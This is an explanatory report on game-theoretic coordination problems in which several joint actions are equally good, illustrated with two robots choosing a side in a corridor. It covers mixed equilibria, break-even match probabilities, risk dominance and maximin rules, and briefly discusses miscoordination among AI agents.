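# Catastrophic miscoordination among equally good joint actions

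## What is the problem of choosing among equally good joint actions?

A coordination problem with equally good solutions arises when several agents want the same thing, more than one combination of their choices would achieve it equally well, and each has to choose without knowing what the others will do. For example, two delivery robots heading towards each other along a narrow corridor will pass equally well if both keep left or both keep right, but they will collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. One firm owns both robots and pays for any crash, so they share an interest in avoiding one, but that interest gives neither robot a reason to prefer one side.

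Economists and philosophers have studied such problems for decades, mostly using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed them in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and the philosopher David Lewis used them in *Convention* (1969) to explain how social rules can exist without anyone having agreed to them. Lewis's examples include two people who want to meet and care little where, two rowers who need a common rhythm, and drivers on a winding two-lane road. A mismatch is only a nuisance in most of these cases, but it can kill drivers, and this report is about such severe cases.

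### The terms and the running game

A *joint action* is the combination of choices that all the agents make, such as "left, left". In a *common-payoff game*, any given joint action gives all agents the same payoff. That is, u_i(a) = u_j(a) for every joint action a and any two agents i and j, where u_i(a) is agent i's payoff from a. The standard textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) illustrates this with two drivers approaching each other in a country with no traffic rules.

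An agent plays a *pure strategy* if it picks one action with certainty, and a *mixed strategy* if it chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Because each agent randomizes independently, two robots that both randomize between left and right will sometimes collide.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. The equilibrium is *strict* if every agent would lose by such a change. *Miscoordination* occurs when the agents aim at different equilibria, so their joint action belongs to none of them. A *safe action* guarantees a modest payoff whatever the others do.

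The following game assigns a reward to each pair of choices the robots can make in the corridor. Each robot chooses A (keep left), B (keep right) or S (pull into a doorway and wait). Each cell has one number because both robots receive the same reward.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: S |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 10 | −L | 2 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −L | 10 | 2 |
| **Agent 1: S** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

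A clean pass has a payoff of 10. If either robot waits, the parcels arrive late and both robots get 2. A collision has a payoff of −L, where L is a positive number that will vary. L = 1 might represent scratched paint, and L = 1,000 a fire in the building. Textbook versions usually score any mismatch as 0, which hides the difference between minor and disastrous collisions. The textbook chapter *Examples* remarks that people who meet in a hallway often seem to pick a side at random. If they block each other, they sidestep briefly before getting past. Drivers rarely choose sides at random. The driving game does have an equilibrium in which each driver tosses a fair coin, but *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (2010) calls this way of playing "rather risky" on a real road.

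A cell of the running game is a pure equilibrium if neither robot can gain by changing its action alone. (A, A) is an equilibrium because a robot that switches to B gets −L instead of 10, and one that switches to S gets 2. The same holds for (B, B). (A, B) is not an equilibrium, because either robot would gain by switching to the other's action. Nor is (A, S), because the waiting robot would gain by switching to A. (S, S) is a weak equilibrium, since a robot that switches alone still gets 2. Its payoff is 8 lower than that of the other two equilibria.

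Lewis anticipated games like this. He required a coordination problem to have at least two equilibria that are strict in the sense above, but he allowed an additional weak one. He required strictness because without it there may be no coordination problem. For example, if every combination of choices gives the same payoff, agents who aim at different equilibria still reach one.

Without option B, A would give each robot either 10 or 2, while S would always give 2, so neither would risk anything by choosing A over S. The −L outcome is possible only because there is a second option exactly as good as A, so adding another way to succeed makes success harder.

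### Why the payoffs leave A and B tied

The first robot's best choice is A if the second robot chooses A, and B if the second chooses B. However carefully it reasons, it needs to predict the second robot, which is trying to predict the first. Lewis follows these expectations about expectations through several levels. Whatever those levels add, the payoffs themselves give no reason to prefer A or B at any of them.

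If the robots instead compare whole joint actions and aim for the best equilibrium, they can rule out (S, S), but two strict equilibria remain, each paying 10. Pareto optimality does not separate them either. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for one agent and no worse for the rest, and Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that in a common-payoff game all such outcomes pay the same.

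A more general argument covers any rule that takes in the payoff table and returns an action. Suppose we swap the names A and B for both robots. This swaps the first two rows and the first two columns, and the new table has the same numbers in the same places as the old one. A rule that uses only the numbers must therefore return the same answer for both tables. If that answer is "A", it means "keep left" for the first table and "keep right" for the second, so the rule's choice depended on the label. A rule that depends only on the payoffs must treat A and B alike, so it cannot recommend one over the other. It can recommend S, recommend a mixed strategy that gives A and B equal chances, or report that either will do.

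This argument holds for any L, because the swap leaves the table unchanged whether L is 1 or a million. A worse collision gives the robots a stronger reason to agree, but it doesn't help them choose what to agree on.

The robots might still avoid a crash. Both could reasonably pick A because it comes first in the alphabet. But each would need a reason to expect the other to do the same, and that reason has to come from outside the table, such as from a traffic rule or a habit formed in earlier meetings. *Convention for One Thought* (2026), a philosophical treatment, starts from the same feature of Lewis's simplest game, where it matters far more that the players match than which side they match on.

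### Matching, differing and the choice of labels

The robots in the corridor must choose the same action if the actions are described as left and right, but different actions if they are described as east and west. If the corridor runs north to south, the robot travelling north keeps left by staying on the west side, and the robot travelling south keeps left by staying on the east side.

The same flip occurs in the running game if we swap the letters A and B for agent 2 only and change nothing physical. The cells in which both agents choose the same letter now hold −L, and the cells with one A and one B hold 10. Lewis gives the example of a dropped telephone call, where the connection returns only if one person calls back and the other waits. The two must act differently if their options are described as "call back" and "wait", but alike if the options are "call back if you were the original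 caller" and "call back if you were not". He concludes that whether people must act alike depends on how their actions are described, and that what matters is which combinations are equilibria. CORE Econ's *Coordination games and conflicts of interest* accordingly uses one name for games that require matching actions and games that require different ones, and its example is two farmers who do best by growing different crops.

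The relabelling makes no difference for two strangers, but it matters when the agents are copies of each other. Two copies of one program, given the same inputs and no independent source of chance, will choose the same word. The robots will therefore pass each other if the program's options are "left" and "right", but crash every time if the options are "east" and "west". *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, an essay on how an agent should reason about its duplicates, sets up the same contrast with pennies that must either match or differ.

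Randomizing only partly solves the problem for identical copies of an agent. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) show this in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* with two identical self-driving taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. The taxis earn 2 if they split up and 1 if they go to the same place. If both taxis must follow the same strategy, the best they can do is each toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues then make each group large enough to need both taxis and change the payoff to 1 for a match and 0 for a split. Now a shared strategy of always driving home earns the full 1, and the fair coin is the worst shared strategy. So a designer who writes one program for many agents cannot treat matching and differing as the same problem with the actions relabeled, even though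 a game theorist studying separate agents can.

### Three games that look similar

Three famous games also turn on what the other agent will do, and their remedies do not carry over well.

In the stag hunt, which Lewis takes from Rousseau, hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them leaves to catch a rabbit, the stag escapes. One equilibrium is better for everybody, so the hunters can tell from the payoffs which one to aim for, but a hunter may not be confident that the others will stay. Lewis reasonably counts the stag hunt as a coordination problem, but it doesn't involve choosing among equally good joint actions.

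In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to see a film together, but each prefers a different one. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's version, the wife gets 2 and the husband 1 if they see her choice, the reverse if they see his, and both get 0 if they go to different films. The two equilibria are equally good only when the payoffs are added together. The couple would have to bargain over which to choose, because each gets more from a different one.

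In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gains by defecting whatever the other does. In the textbook's version, two internet users each choose between software that slows down when the network is congested and software that does not. If both choose software that slows down, each has a delay of 1 millisecond. If only one does, that user has a delay of 4 milliseconds and the other has none. Both therefore defect by choosing software that does not slow down, and each has a delay of 3 milliseconds.

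Letting the agents talk beforehand doesn't change the prisoner's dilemma, according to Shoham and Leyton-Brown, because each agent still does better by defecting. The film-goers can argue about which film to see. The two robots only need one of them to announce "left" and the other to hear it, since neither has a reason to lie or to ignore what it hears. Their game is hard only because they must choose without communicating and without a rule.

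### Miscoordination beside conflict and collusion

That difference in motives underlies a classification now common in AI safety work. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort failures among AI agents by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. It covers any outcome where someone could be better off without anyone being worse off, from a depleted fishery to a war. *Collusion* is cooperation that people did not want, such as pricing programs jointly keeping prices high.

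Under their strict definition, agents have "the same goal" only if they rank every outcome identically, as team-mates would if they cared only about whether the team won. Two agents that each want to win the same prize are rivals, even though their aims are symmetric. Hammond and colleagues point out that people rarely meet this standard, since even team-mates care who scores, whereas a designer can give any number of AI agents exactly the same objective. The most likely case is a single owner who deploys several agents on one task. Separately owned vehicles come close, because a collision would do far more harm than any benefit a driver could get from overtaking riskily.

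Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" more broadly than the definition above, to mean the extent to which agents fall short of the best achievable outcome. By that measure, two robots that both wait in doorways have miscoordinated by 8 points, even though they do not collide. The narrower definition distinguishes the loss from caution in (S, S) from the disaster of (A, B), which matters a great deal when L is large.

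When agents share a goal and several joint actions are equally good, designing each agent well does not guarantee a good outcome. A robot that plays its part in (A, A) perfectly still gets −L if it meets one that plays its part in (B, B) perfectly. In a two-player game of pure competition, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that plays its equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least a certain payoff however its opponent behaves. A designer can therefore build it without knowing who the opponent will be.

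Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with language models. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. A vision model described each scene, and the two fine-tuned models chose what to do. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Because the experimenters built in the disagreement, the 77.5% failure rate is not an estimate of how often independently developed systems would clash. The models are also several generations old. Still, training each agent to follow a sound rule made the pair much worse at clearing a path.

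Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that miscoordination will tend to recede as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, whereas greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse. *Institutional AI* (2026), which adopts these three categories, likewise treats miscoordination as the one that can be fixed technically, through standard protocols and shared conventions. This seems right for agents that have time to exchange a message. Hammond and colleagues make an exception for split-second decisions and for settings where communication takes too many resources. Optimism is less justified in these cases, because a more capable agent can work out faster that A and B both yield 10 but cannot learn from that which one its partner has chosen.

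## How often does independent randomising end in disaster, and when is the gamble worth taking?

Two robots that each choose a side at random, with equal chances, collide half the time. To see how this changes with more agents or more options, suppose that n agents choose independently and that each gives every one of m options the same probability, 1/m. The chance that all n choose one particular option is (1/m)^n. They can match on any of the m options, so the chance that they match at all is

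m × (1/m)^n = m^(1−n).

The chance that agents choosing independently and at random all pick the same option is 1/2 for two agents and two options, and 1/16 for five agents and two options. Adding agents lowers this chance more than adding options does, since two agents with five options still match one time in five. Repeated encounters also raise the risk of at least one failure. Two robots that meet ten times and toss fresh coins each time have a 1 in 1,024 chance of never colliding.

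A shared bias makes a match more likely. If both robots choose left with probability 0.9, they match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The uniform mix has the lowest match probability of any mix the agents could share. But a bias helps only if the agents lean the same way. If one robot chooses left with probability 0.9 and the other chooses right with probability 0.9, they match with probability 0.18. A robot that tosses a fair coin matches half the time whatever its partner does, so it avoids the risk of clashing biases but loses the benefit of a shared one.

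### Why the coin toss is an equilibrium however bad the crash

If the doorway is removed from the running game, each robot must choose A or B. If the second robot tosses a fair coin, the first robot's expected payoff is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−L) = (10 − L)/2 whichever it chooses. It therefore can't do better by changing its strategy, and the same is true of the second robot if the first tosses a fair coin. So it is a Nash equilibrium for both robots to toss fair coins, for any value of L. At L = 990, this gives the robots an expected payoff of −490, while either pure equilibrium gives them 10.

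An equilibrium need not be a good or safe way to play. The definition considers only changes that one agent makes alone, and two robots tossing coins can do better only by changing together. *Strategic equilibrium*, a handbook chapter by van Damme (2002), treats equilibrium as a condition on advice. Anyone who recommends one strategy to each player must recommend an equilibrium, because otherwise some player who knows the advice would gain by ignoring it. Meeting this condition shows that the advice does not defeat itself, but not how often the players crash.

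Van Damme also interprets a mixed strategy as one player's belief about what another will do, so no one has to actually randomise. A robot with no information about which side its partner will take faces the same odds as one whose partner tosses a coin, even if the partner chose a side long ago.

The coin equilibrium is fragile. If the second robot chooses A with probability p, the first gains an average of (10 + L)(2p − 1) by choosing A over B. At L = 990 and p = 0.51, that is 20 points, twice the value of a clean pass. Agents who can observe such a bias will usually amplify it. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, note that under a broad range of learning processes, populations leave the mixed equilibrium and settle on a pure one. In their model, newcomers to a large population observe a random sample of others and choose the best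 reply to what they saw. If some newcomers see small samples and others large ones, however, frequent mismatches can persist indefinitely. But their guarantee for symmetric games does not cover options that are exactly balanced, as A and B are here.

In this model, behaviour depends only on the relative sizes of the gains from switching. The population therefore follows the same path, and takes the same number of meetings to settle on a side, whether the loss from a mismatch (L) is 1 or 1,000.

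### What the doorway changes

When S is available again, going ahead against a partner who tosses a fair coin between A and B still has an expected payoff of (10 − L)/2, but waiting gives 2. Going ahead is better only if L is below 6. Above 6, a robot gains by switching to S, so the pair of coin tosses is no longer an equilibrium. A terrible crash therefore rules out the coin toss only if the robots have something better to switch to.

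The threshold of 6 stays the same if the partner sometimes waits, because when it waits, both robots get 2 whatever the first robot does.

More agents make the gamble much worse. Suppose five robots arrive at a junction. Each gets 10 if all five choose the same side, −L if they all go ahead but fail to match, and 2 if any of them waits. If they all toss coins to choose a side, they match one time in sixteen. Even if L were 0, each robot would average only 10/16, or about 0.6, which is less than the 2 it would get by waiting.

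### The break-even match probability

A robot usually has some evidence about its partner, such as earlier meetings or knowledge of who built it. Let q be its estimate of the chance that the partner takes the same side as it does, given that the partner does not wait. Going ahead has an expected payoff of 10q − L(1 − q), and it is at least as good as waiting when

10q − L(1 − q) ≥ 2, which means q ≥ (2 + L)/(10 + L).

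The right-hand side is the *break-even match probability*. Subtracting it from one gives 8/(10 + L), the highest mismatch rate at which going ahead is still worthwhile.

| L | Break-even match probability | Highest tolerable mismatch rate | Expected payoff of going ahead against a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 8 in 11 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| 90 | 0.92 | 8 in 100 | −40 |
| 990 | 0.992 | 8 in 1,000 | −490 |
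| 9,990 | 0.9992 | 8 in 10,000 | −4,990 |

When L is below 6, a robot never has a reason to wait, because it can expect to match at least half the time by choosing the side it thinks is more likely. When L is large, small errors in q matter a lot. At L = 990, each percentage point of q changes the expected payoff by 10 points, as much as a clean pass earns. A robot that is 99% sure of matching expects a payoff of exactly 0 from going ahead and should wait.

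Such confidence takes a lot of evidence to justify. Suppose a robot has met many independently drawn partners of the same kind and matched with every one. By the usual 95% standard, it needs 36 such meetings to rule out a match probability below 0.92, and 373 to rule out one below 0.992. The requirement is stricter for five robots, because a robot that chooses A needs all four others to choose A as well. If they choose independently, each must choose A with a probability of about 0.98 at L = 90 and 0.998 at L = 990.

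Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, imagine a bet in which you win 10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose 90,000 if that person declines. Declining costs you nothing, so accepting breaks even if the other person accepts with probability 0.9. They suspect that many people would hesitate even after discussing it with the other person, although this is a guess and not an experimental result.

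The formula can also fail when the arithmetic is right, because it uses each robot's own estimate. Two robots can both be 99.9% sure and still crash if one is sure of left and the other is sure of right. A high q makes it reasonable for a robot to go ahead, but the pair is safe only if both estimates favour the same side.

*The Value of a Coordination Game* (Kets, Kager and Sandroni, 2022) models players who cannot talk to each other. Each starts with an impulse towards one action, expects the other player to share it to some extent, and adjusts their choice until they no longer want to change. If both equilibria are equally good and neither action stands out strongly, the players match more than half the time but not always. When A and B are the only actions, L has no effect on how often they match, because whatever its value, a player finds A and B equally attractive when the other player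 seems equally likely to choose either. A worse crash therefore raises the match probability the robots need for the gamble to be worth taking, but not the probability they achieve. At L = 990, a match probability between 1/2 and 1 gives an expected payoff between −490 and 10.

Kets and colleagues also show that encouraging people to aim for the better outcome can backfire. Their example is a subsidy for investors in an economy where nobody invests, although everyone would gain if all did. A subsidy that persuades only some people to invest can lower average welfare, even though it reduces nobody's payoff from any combination of choices. This happens when the payoffs from mismatched choices are low enough and investing was not too risky to begin with.

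The robots at the doorway are better protected than that, because waiting always gives them a payoff of 2. If they estimate q accurately, they go ahead only when they expect at least 2, so raising the reward for a clean pass cannot leave them worse off on average than waiting. If they overestimate q, a higher reward can leave them worse off. With L = 90, raising the reward from 10 to 14 lowers the break-even probability from 0.92 to about 0.88. Robots that estimate q at 0.9 will then stop waiting, and if they really match only 80% of the time, their expected payoff falls from 2 to −6.8.

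### Risk dominance

The best-known rule for choosing among equilibria by their riskiness is *risk dominance*, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed in 1988. For two players with two options each, van Damme and Carlsson explain, one calculates how much each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, then multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either option.

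The rule is useful in the stag hunt, where one equilibrium is better but riskier. Suppose hunting the stag pays 1 if both hunters do it and 0 to a hunter who tries it alone, while catching hares pays x for certain. Catching hares is risk dominant if x is above 1/2. Between A and B, though, the rule gives a tie. A robot that switches alone loses 10 + L, whether it leaves (A, A) or (B, B), so the product of the two robots' losses is (10 + L)² at both equilibria, whatever L is.

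Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) studied populations in which successful strategies spread but some players keep changing strategy at random. They found that in symmetric two-player games with two strict equilibria, large populations end up at the risk-dominant one in the long run. When A and B tie, neither is risk-dominant, so this result does not predict which one a population will adopt.

Risk dominance can also mislead when applied to two equilibria in isolation. Consider only A and S. A robot that leaves (A, A) for S loses 8, and one that leaves (S, S) for A loses nothing. The products of the two robots' losses are 64 and 0, so (A, A) is risk dominant over (S, S) however bad a crash would be. This comparison leaves out the danger in choosing A, which is that the other robot may choose B.

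With more than two players, the theories in this family also disagree about how much group size matters. Van Damme and Carlsson consider stag hunts with larger groups. If success needs every hunter, Harsanyi and Selten's version favours the safe option above a threshold payoff that falls as the group grows. Solving their condition gives a threshold of about 0.28 of the stag's value for five hunters, compared with 0.5 for two. Werner Güth's rival version keeps the threshold at 0.5 for any number of hunters, which van Damme and Carlsson find somewhat counterintuitive. The match probabilities above support their view, since a plan that needs everyone's cooperation is more likely to fail in a larger group.

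### Equally good outcomes with unequal losses around them

So far A and B have differed only in name, but equilibria with the same payoff can differ greatly in how bad a mismatch is. Suppose the robots can also choose C, a wide side corridor where everyone moves slowly. Matching on A, B or C has a payoff of 10. An A–B mismatch has a payoff of −1,000, but any mismatch involving C has a payoff of only −1. This example omits the doorway for now.

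| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 10 | −1,000 | −1 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −1,000 | 10 | −1 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −1 | −1 | 10 |

All three matches are strict equilibria with the same value, so a robot that looks only at what success pays will find nothing to choose between them. Now suppose it thinks its partner equally likely to choose each option. The expected payoffs are

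- A: (10 − 1,000 − 1)/3 ≈ −330
- B: the same
- C: (10 − 1 − 1)/3 ≈ 2.7.

C is better by more than 300 points. It can be better even for a robot that strongly expects its partner to choose A. If the partner chooses A with probability 0.90, B with 0.01 and C with 0.09, choosing A has an expected payoff of about −1.1 and choosing C about 0. The 1% chance of B lowers A's expected payoff by 10 points, which cancels the expected gain from matching on A.

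The losses also distinguish C from A and B. Swapping the names A and C changes the table, although swapping A and B still does not. A rule that uses only the payoffs can therefore select C, and if both robots follow that rule they will match.

Comparing C with A by risk dominance, two options at a time, misses this. A robot that leaves (A, A) for C loses 11, and so does one that leaves (C, C) for A, so the two equilibria tie. Counting deviations to B as well would be even more misleading, because a robot that leaves (A, A) for B loses 1,010, which makes (A, A) look especially stable. That loss gives a robot that expects A a strong reason to stay with it, but it also makes A dangerous for a robot that does not know what to expect. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe the intuition behind risk dominance in terms closer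 to the robots' problem: an equilibrium is risky if you would lose a lot by playing your part in it when others do not.

Liu and colleagues also point out that treating all listed options as equally likely gives more weight to an option that is listed more than once, though nothing real has changed. Suppose the designer lists A twice, as "left at normal speed" and "left slightly slower", and the difference in speed doesn't affect the outcome. A uniform belief over the four listed options now gives A a probability of 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each. The expected payoff of C falls from about 2.7 to 1.75. If the doorway, which pays 2, is available again, relabelling alone has made C a worse choice than the doorway, when before it was a better one. C still beats A and B by a wide margin, so in this example the ranking of the three corridors is more trustworthy than the decision whether to enter any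 of them.

A robot can compare options by their worst case (maximin) or by how far they could fall short of the best choice (regret) without needing a probability for each option, but both standards have drawbacks.

### Why a ratio does not measure disaster

Istrate proposed a single number to measure how much harm independent choice can do when agents choose whatever action would be best if everyone chose it. He calls these actions "Kantian", after the rule that one should act as one would want everybody to act. In the game of A and B, both actions are Kantian.

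In *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)*, Istrate (2021) defines the *price of miscoordination* for symmetric games in which every payoff is strictly positive. It is the largest possible ratio of the best payoff the agents could get by all following one strategy to the payoff they get when they mix only Kantian actions. Istrate proves that the price lies between 1 and r^(k−1) for k players and r pure Kantian actions, provided that no mismatch gives any player more than the best match.

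The proof uses the match probability from the start of this section. Payoffs are scaled so that a match on a Kantian action has a payoff of 1 and a mismatch has a payoff of at least 0. The expected payoff is therefore at least the chance of a match. If all players use the same mix, that chance is lowest when they choose uniformly, and it then equals r^(1−k). The price is therefore at most r^(k−1), which is 2 for two robots with two sides and 16 for five robots. It is 1 if mismatches have the same payoff as matches.

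The ratio can approach the upper end of the result but not reach it, because that would require a mismatch payoff of exactly 0 and the definition allows only strictly positive payoffs. The proof also assumes that every player uses the same mix of actions. If one robot always chooses A and the other always chooses B, they get the mismatch payoff every time, and the ratio grows without limit as that payoff approaches 0.

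The larger problem for the robots is that a collision has a negative payoff. The following table shows the ratio when each robot flips a fair coin in the game without the doorway. The fourth column adds L to every payoff before taking the ratio, so that a crash scores 0.

| L | Expected payoff | 10 divided by expected payoff | The same ratio after adding L | Expected loss compared with matching |
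|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 90 | −40 | −0.25 | 2 | 50 |
| 990 | −490 | −0.02 | 2 | 500 |

The unadjusted ratio rises as L approaches 10, is undefined at 10, and then turns negative and shrinks towards 0 as the crash gets worse. Adding L removes the negative numbers, but the ratio is then 2 however severe the crash is. The expected loss in the last column, (10 + L)/2, grows with the severity of the crash because it is a difference rather than a ratio.

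An earlier measure with the same name has the same problem. *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, by Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues, studies several agencies guarding the same targets, such as police and coast guard patrols at a port. The measure is the ratio between the best result the agencies can achieve by coordinating their random patrols and the best they can achieve by randomising independently. In one example with two patrols and three targets, coordinated patrols protect each target with probability 2/3 and independent ones with probability 0.618, a ratio of about 1.08. Jiang and colleagues say the ratio is meaningful only for non-negative payoffs, and they suggest shifting negative ones upwards. The shifted ratio then indicates what share of the gap between the worst and best outcomes miscoordination accounts for, but not how large the gap is.

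Their measure would also miss the robots' problem. It assumes that the agents have found their best independent strategies, and for the robots those are "both choose A" or "both choose B", which already earn the full 10. The measure therefore equals 1, which indicates no loss from choosing separately. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the best independent strategies itself takes some coordination, which the robots lack.

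## What does a worst-case standard recommend, and what does it cost?

A robot that cannot estimate its chance of matching can still compare how badly each option might turn out. Under the *maximin* rule, it chooses the action, or mix of actions, whose worst case is least bad. "Worst case" has two meanings for a robot that randomises.

In the game without the doorway, a robot that tosses a fair coin between A and B averages (10 − L)/2 whatever its partner does. This is the coin toss's *guaranteed average*, the worst case over the partner's choices after averaging over the coin's outcomes. On any single toss, the coin may pick the wrong action, so the *guaranteed minimum* is −L. At L = 990, the guaranteed average is −490 and the guaranteed minimum is −990.

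Game theorists usually use "guaranteed payoff" to mean a guaranteed average. *Mixed Strategies and Strictly vs. Non-Strictly Determined Zero-Sum Games*, a university teaching page, explains that randomising can secure a higher expected payoff than any single action can. Leśniak (2018), in *Playing Cooperatively with Possibly Treacherous Partner*, gives the example of matching pennies, where one player wins 1 from the other if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Neither player can be sure of more than −1 in a single round, although a player who randomises evenly averages 0. Leśniak therefore separates what a player can guarantee in one round from what a player can gamble on over many. The average is a reasonable standard for an owner who pays for scratched paint a thousand times a year, but not for an owner whose building burns down, because that owner bears the whole loss at once.

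### Equilibrium or maximin?

In the 1960s Harsanyi pointed out games in which it is unclear why anyone should play their part in an equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) work through one of them in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*. The two players have different interests, so each cell lists the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
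| **x** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **y** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses x with probability 4/5 and averages 1.5, but that average falls to 0.4 if the column player chooses y. The row player's maximin strategy, which chooses x with probability 1/4, guarantees an average of 1.5. Similarly, the column player averages 1.6 in equilibrium and can guarantee 1.6 with maximin. Maximin therefore seems to offer both players the same payoff without the risk, but two maximin players are not in equilibrium. A column player who expected the row player to use maximin could choose x and average 3.25.

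Harsanyi recommended maximin in such games. According to Ismail's *Maximin equilibrium* (2014), Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972), but thought maximin seemed preferable. Their paper also questioned the standard advice for games of pure competition. Davis responded in *Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1974) that they had reopened matters long considered settled. By 1985 Aumann was firmer, and found it hard to see why players would use their equilibrium strategies in games like Harsanyi's.

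Ismail shows how fragile the case for maximin is. He starts from a game equivalent to Aumann and Maschler's, in which both the equilibrium and the maximin strategies give the players average payoffs of 3 and 4. He then gives each player an extra action, "trick", which pays its user 0 and leaves an opponent who does not also use it with a tiny loss. The old actions no longer guarantee even 0, so the trick becomes each player's maximin strategy, and both players get 0 when they use it. The old equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because a player who switched to the trick alone would get 0 instead of 3 or 4.

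In a common-payoff game with two agents and two actions, the mixed equilibrium and maximin do not conflict, because they are the same mix. Write a and d for the payoffs of the two matches, (A, A) and (B, B), and b and c for those of the mismatches, (A, B) and (B, A). Both matches pay more than either mismatch. If agent 1 chooses A with probability p, its expected payoff is

- pa + (1 − p)c if agent 2 chooses A
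- pb + (1 − p)d if agent 2 chooses B.

The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is as large as possible where they are equal. That value of p is the maximin mix. It is also the equilibrium mix, because in a mixed equilibrium agent 1 must leave agent 2 indifferent between A and B, and agent 2's payoffs are these same two numbers. Solving gives

p = (d − c)/(a − c + d − b), with a guaranteed average of (ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c).

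In the corridor without a doorway, p is 1/2 and the guaranteed average is (10 − L)/2, as before.

When one player has at least two actions and the other at least three, maximin can give both players more than every equilibrium, and Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that such games are not rare flukes. This cannot happen in a common-payoff game, because its best joint action is always an equilibrium. Maximin can still beat a failed attempt to reach an equilibrium, though. Another of their games has two pure equilibria, and players who choose at random between them average 1.75 each, while a maximin action guarantees each player 2. The robots face the same figures at L = 6.5, with an average of 1.75 from tossing coins and 2 from the doorway.

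### Four cautious rules at the doorway

Among the three single actions, maximin always picks S, whose worst case is 2, compared with −L for A or B. If a robot may randomise and is judged by its guaranteed average, S is no longer always the only best choice. No strategy can guarantee more than 2, because the partner may wait. S guarantees 2 at every L, but so does a fair coin toss between A and B when L is 6 or less. When L is below 6, the coin toss also averages more than S against a partner who goes ahead, but maximin alone still ranks the two equally.

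*Minimax regret* picks the choice with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best it could have done had it known what the others would do. Savage and Niehans proposed it around 1950 for decisions under uncertainty, and *Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) applies it to games, where the uncertainty is about the other players. The best reply to a partner who goes ahead is worth 10, so a robot that waits has a regret of 8, and one that goes ahead on the wrong side has a regret of 10 + L. A robot that can't randomise therefore waits even when a crash would do little damage. A fair coin toss between the sides has an average regret of (10 + L)/2 whichever side the partner takes, which is less than 8 when L is below 6. If the robot can randomise, minimax regret therefore switches from the coin toss to waiting at L = 6. Expected value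 switches at the same point for a robot that thinks A and B equally likely, because the coin toss does as well against the worst partner as against the average one.

Other rules do use the chance of a mismatch but treat disaster specially. Under a *probability cap*, the robot chooses the option with the best expected payoff among those whose chance of disaster is below some limit, such as 1 in 1,000. A *tail-loss measure* averages only the worst outcomes, for example the worst 1%. If the chance of a mismatch, m, is below 1%, the worst 1% of outcomes from going ahead average 10 − 100m(10 + L). This is at least the doorway's payoff of 2 when m is no more than 0.08/(10 + L), one hundredth of the break-even limit for expected value. The rule moves closer to expected value as the share of outcomes averaged grows, and closer to maximin as it shrinks.

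The table gives the highest chance of a mismatch at which a robot goes ahead, given that its partner does not wait.

| Rule | L = 1 | L = 90 | L = 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Cap of 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 0.007 | 0.0008 | 0.00008 |
| Minimax regret, randomising allowed | tosses a coin | waits | waits |
| Maximin over single actions | waits | waits | waits |

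The cap does not depend on L, which makes it far too strict when a mismatch would only scratch some paint. Above L = 7,990 it has no effect, because maximising expected value already requires a lower chance of a crash. If the robot may randomise, a cap can also lead it to take the same dangerous gamble less often instead of avoiding it. Suppose L = 90, the chance of a mismatch is 5%, and the cap is 1%. Going ahead every time averages 5 points but breaks the cap, while going ahead one time in five meets the cap and averages 2.6.

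### What caution gives up

A robot that waits gives up an average of 8 − (10 + L)m compared with one that goes ahead, so waiting is better when this amount is negative.

| | Even odds of a match | 99% chance | 99.99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L = 1** | 2.5 | 7.89 | 7.999 |
| **L = 990** | −492 | −2 | 7.9 |

Maximin recommends waiting in all six cases. Waiting is an excellent choice with a stranger when a crash would be terrible. But it gives up nearly all of the 8 points when a crash would be minor and a match is likely, or when a crash would be terrible but a match is almost certain.

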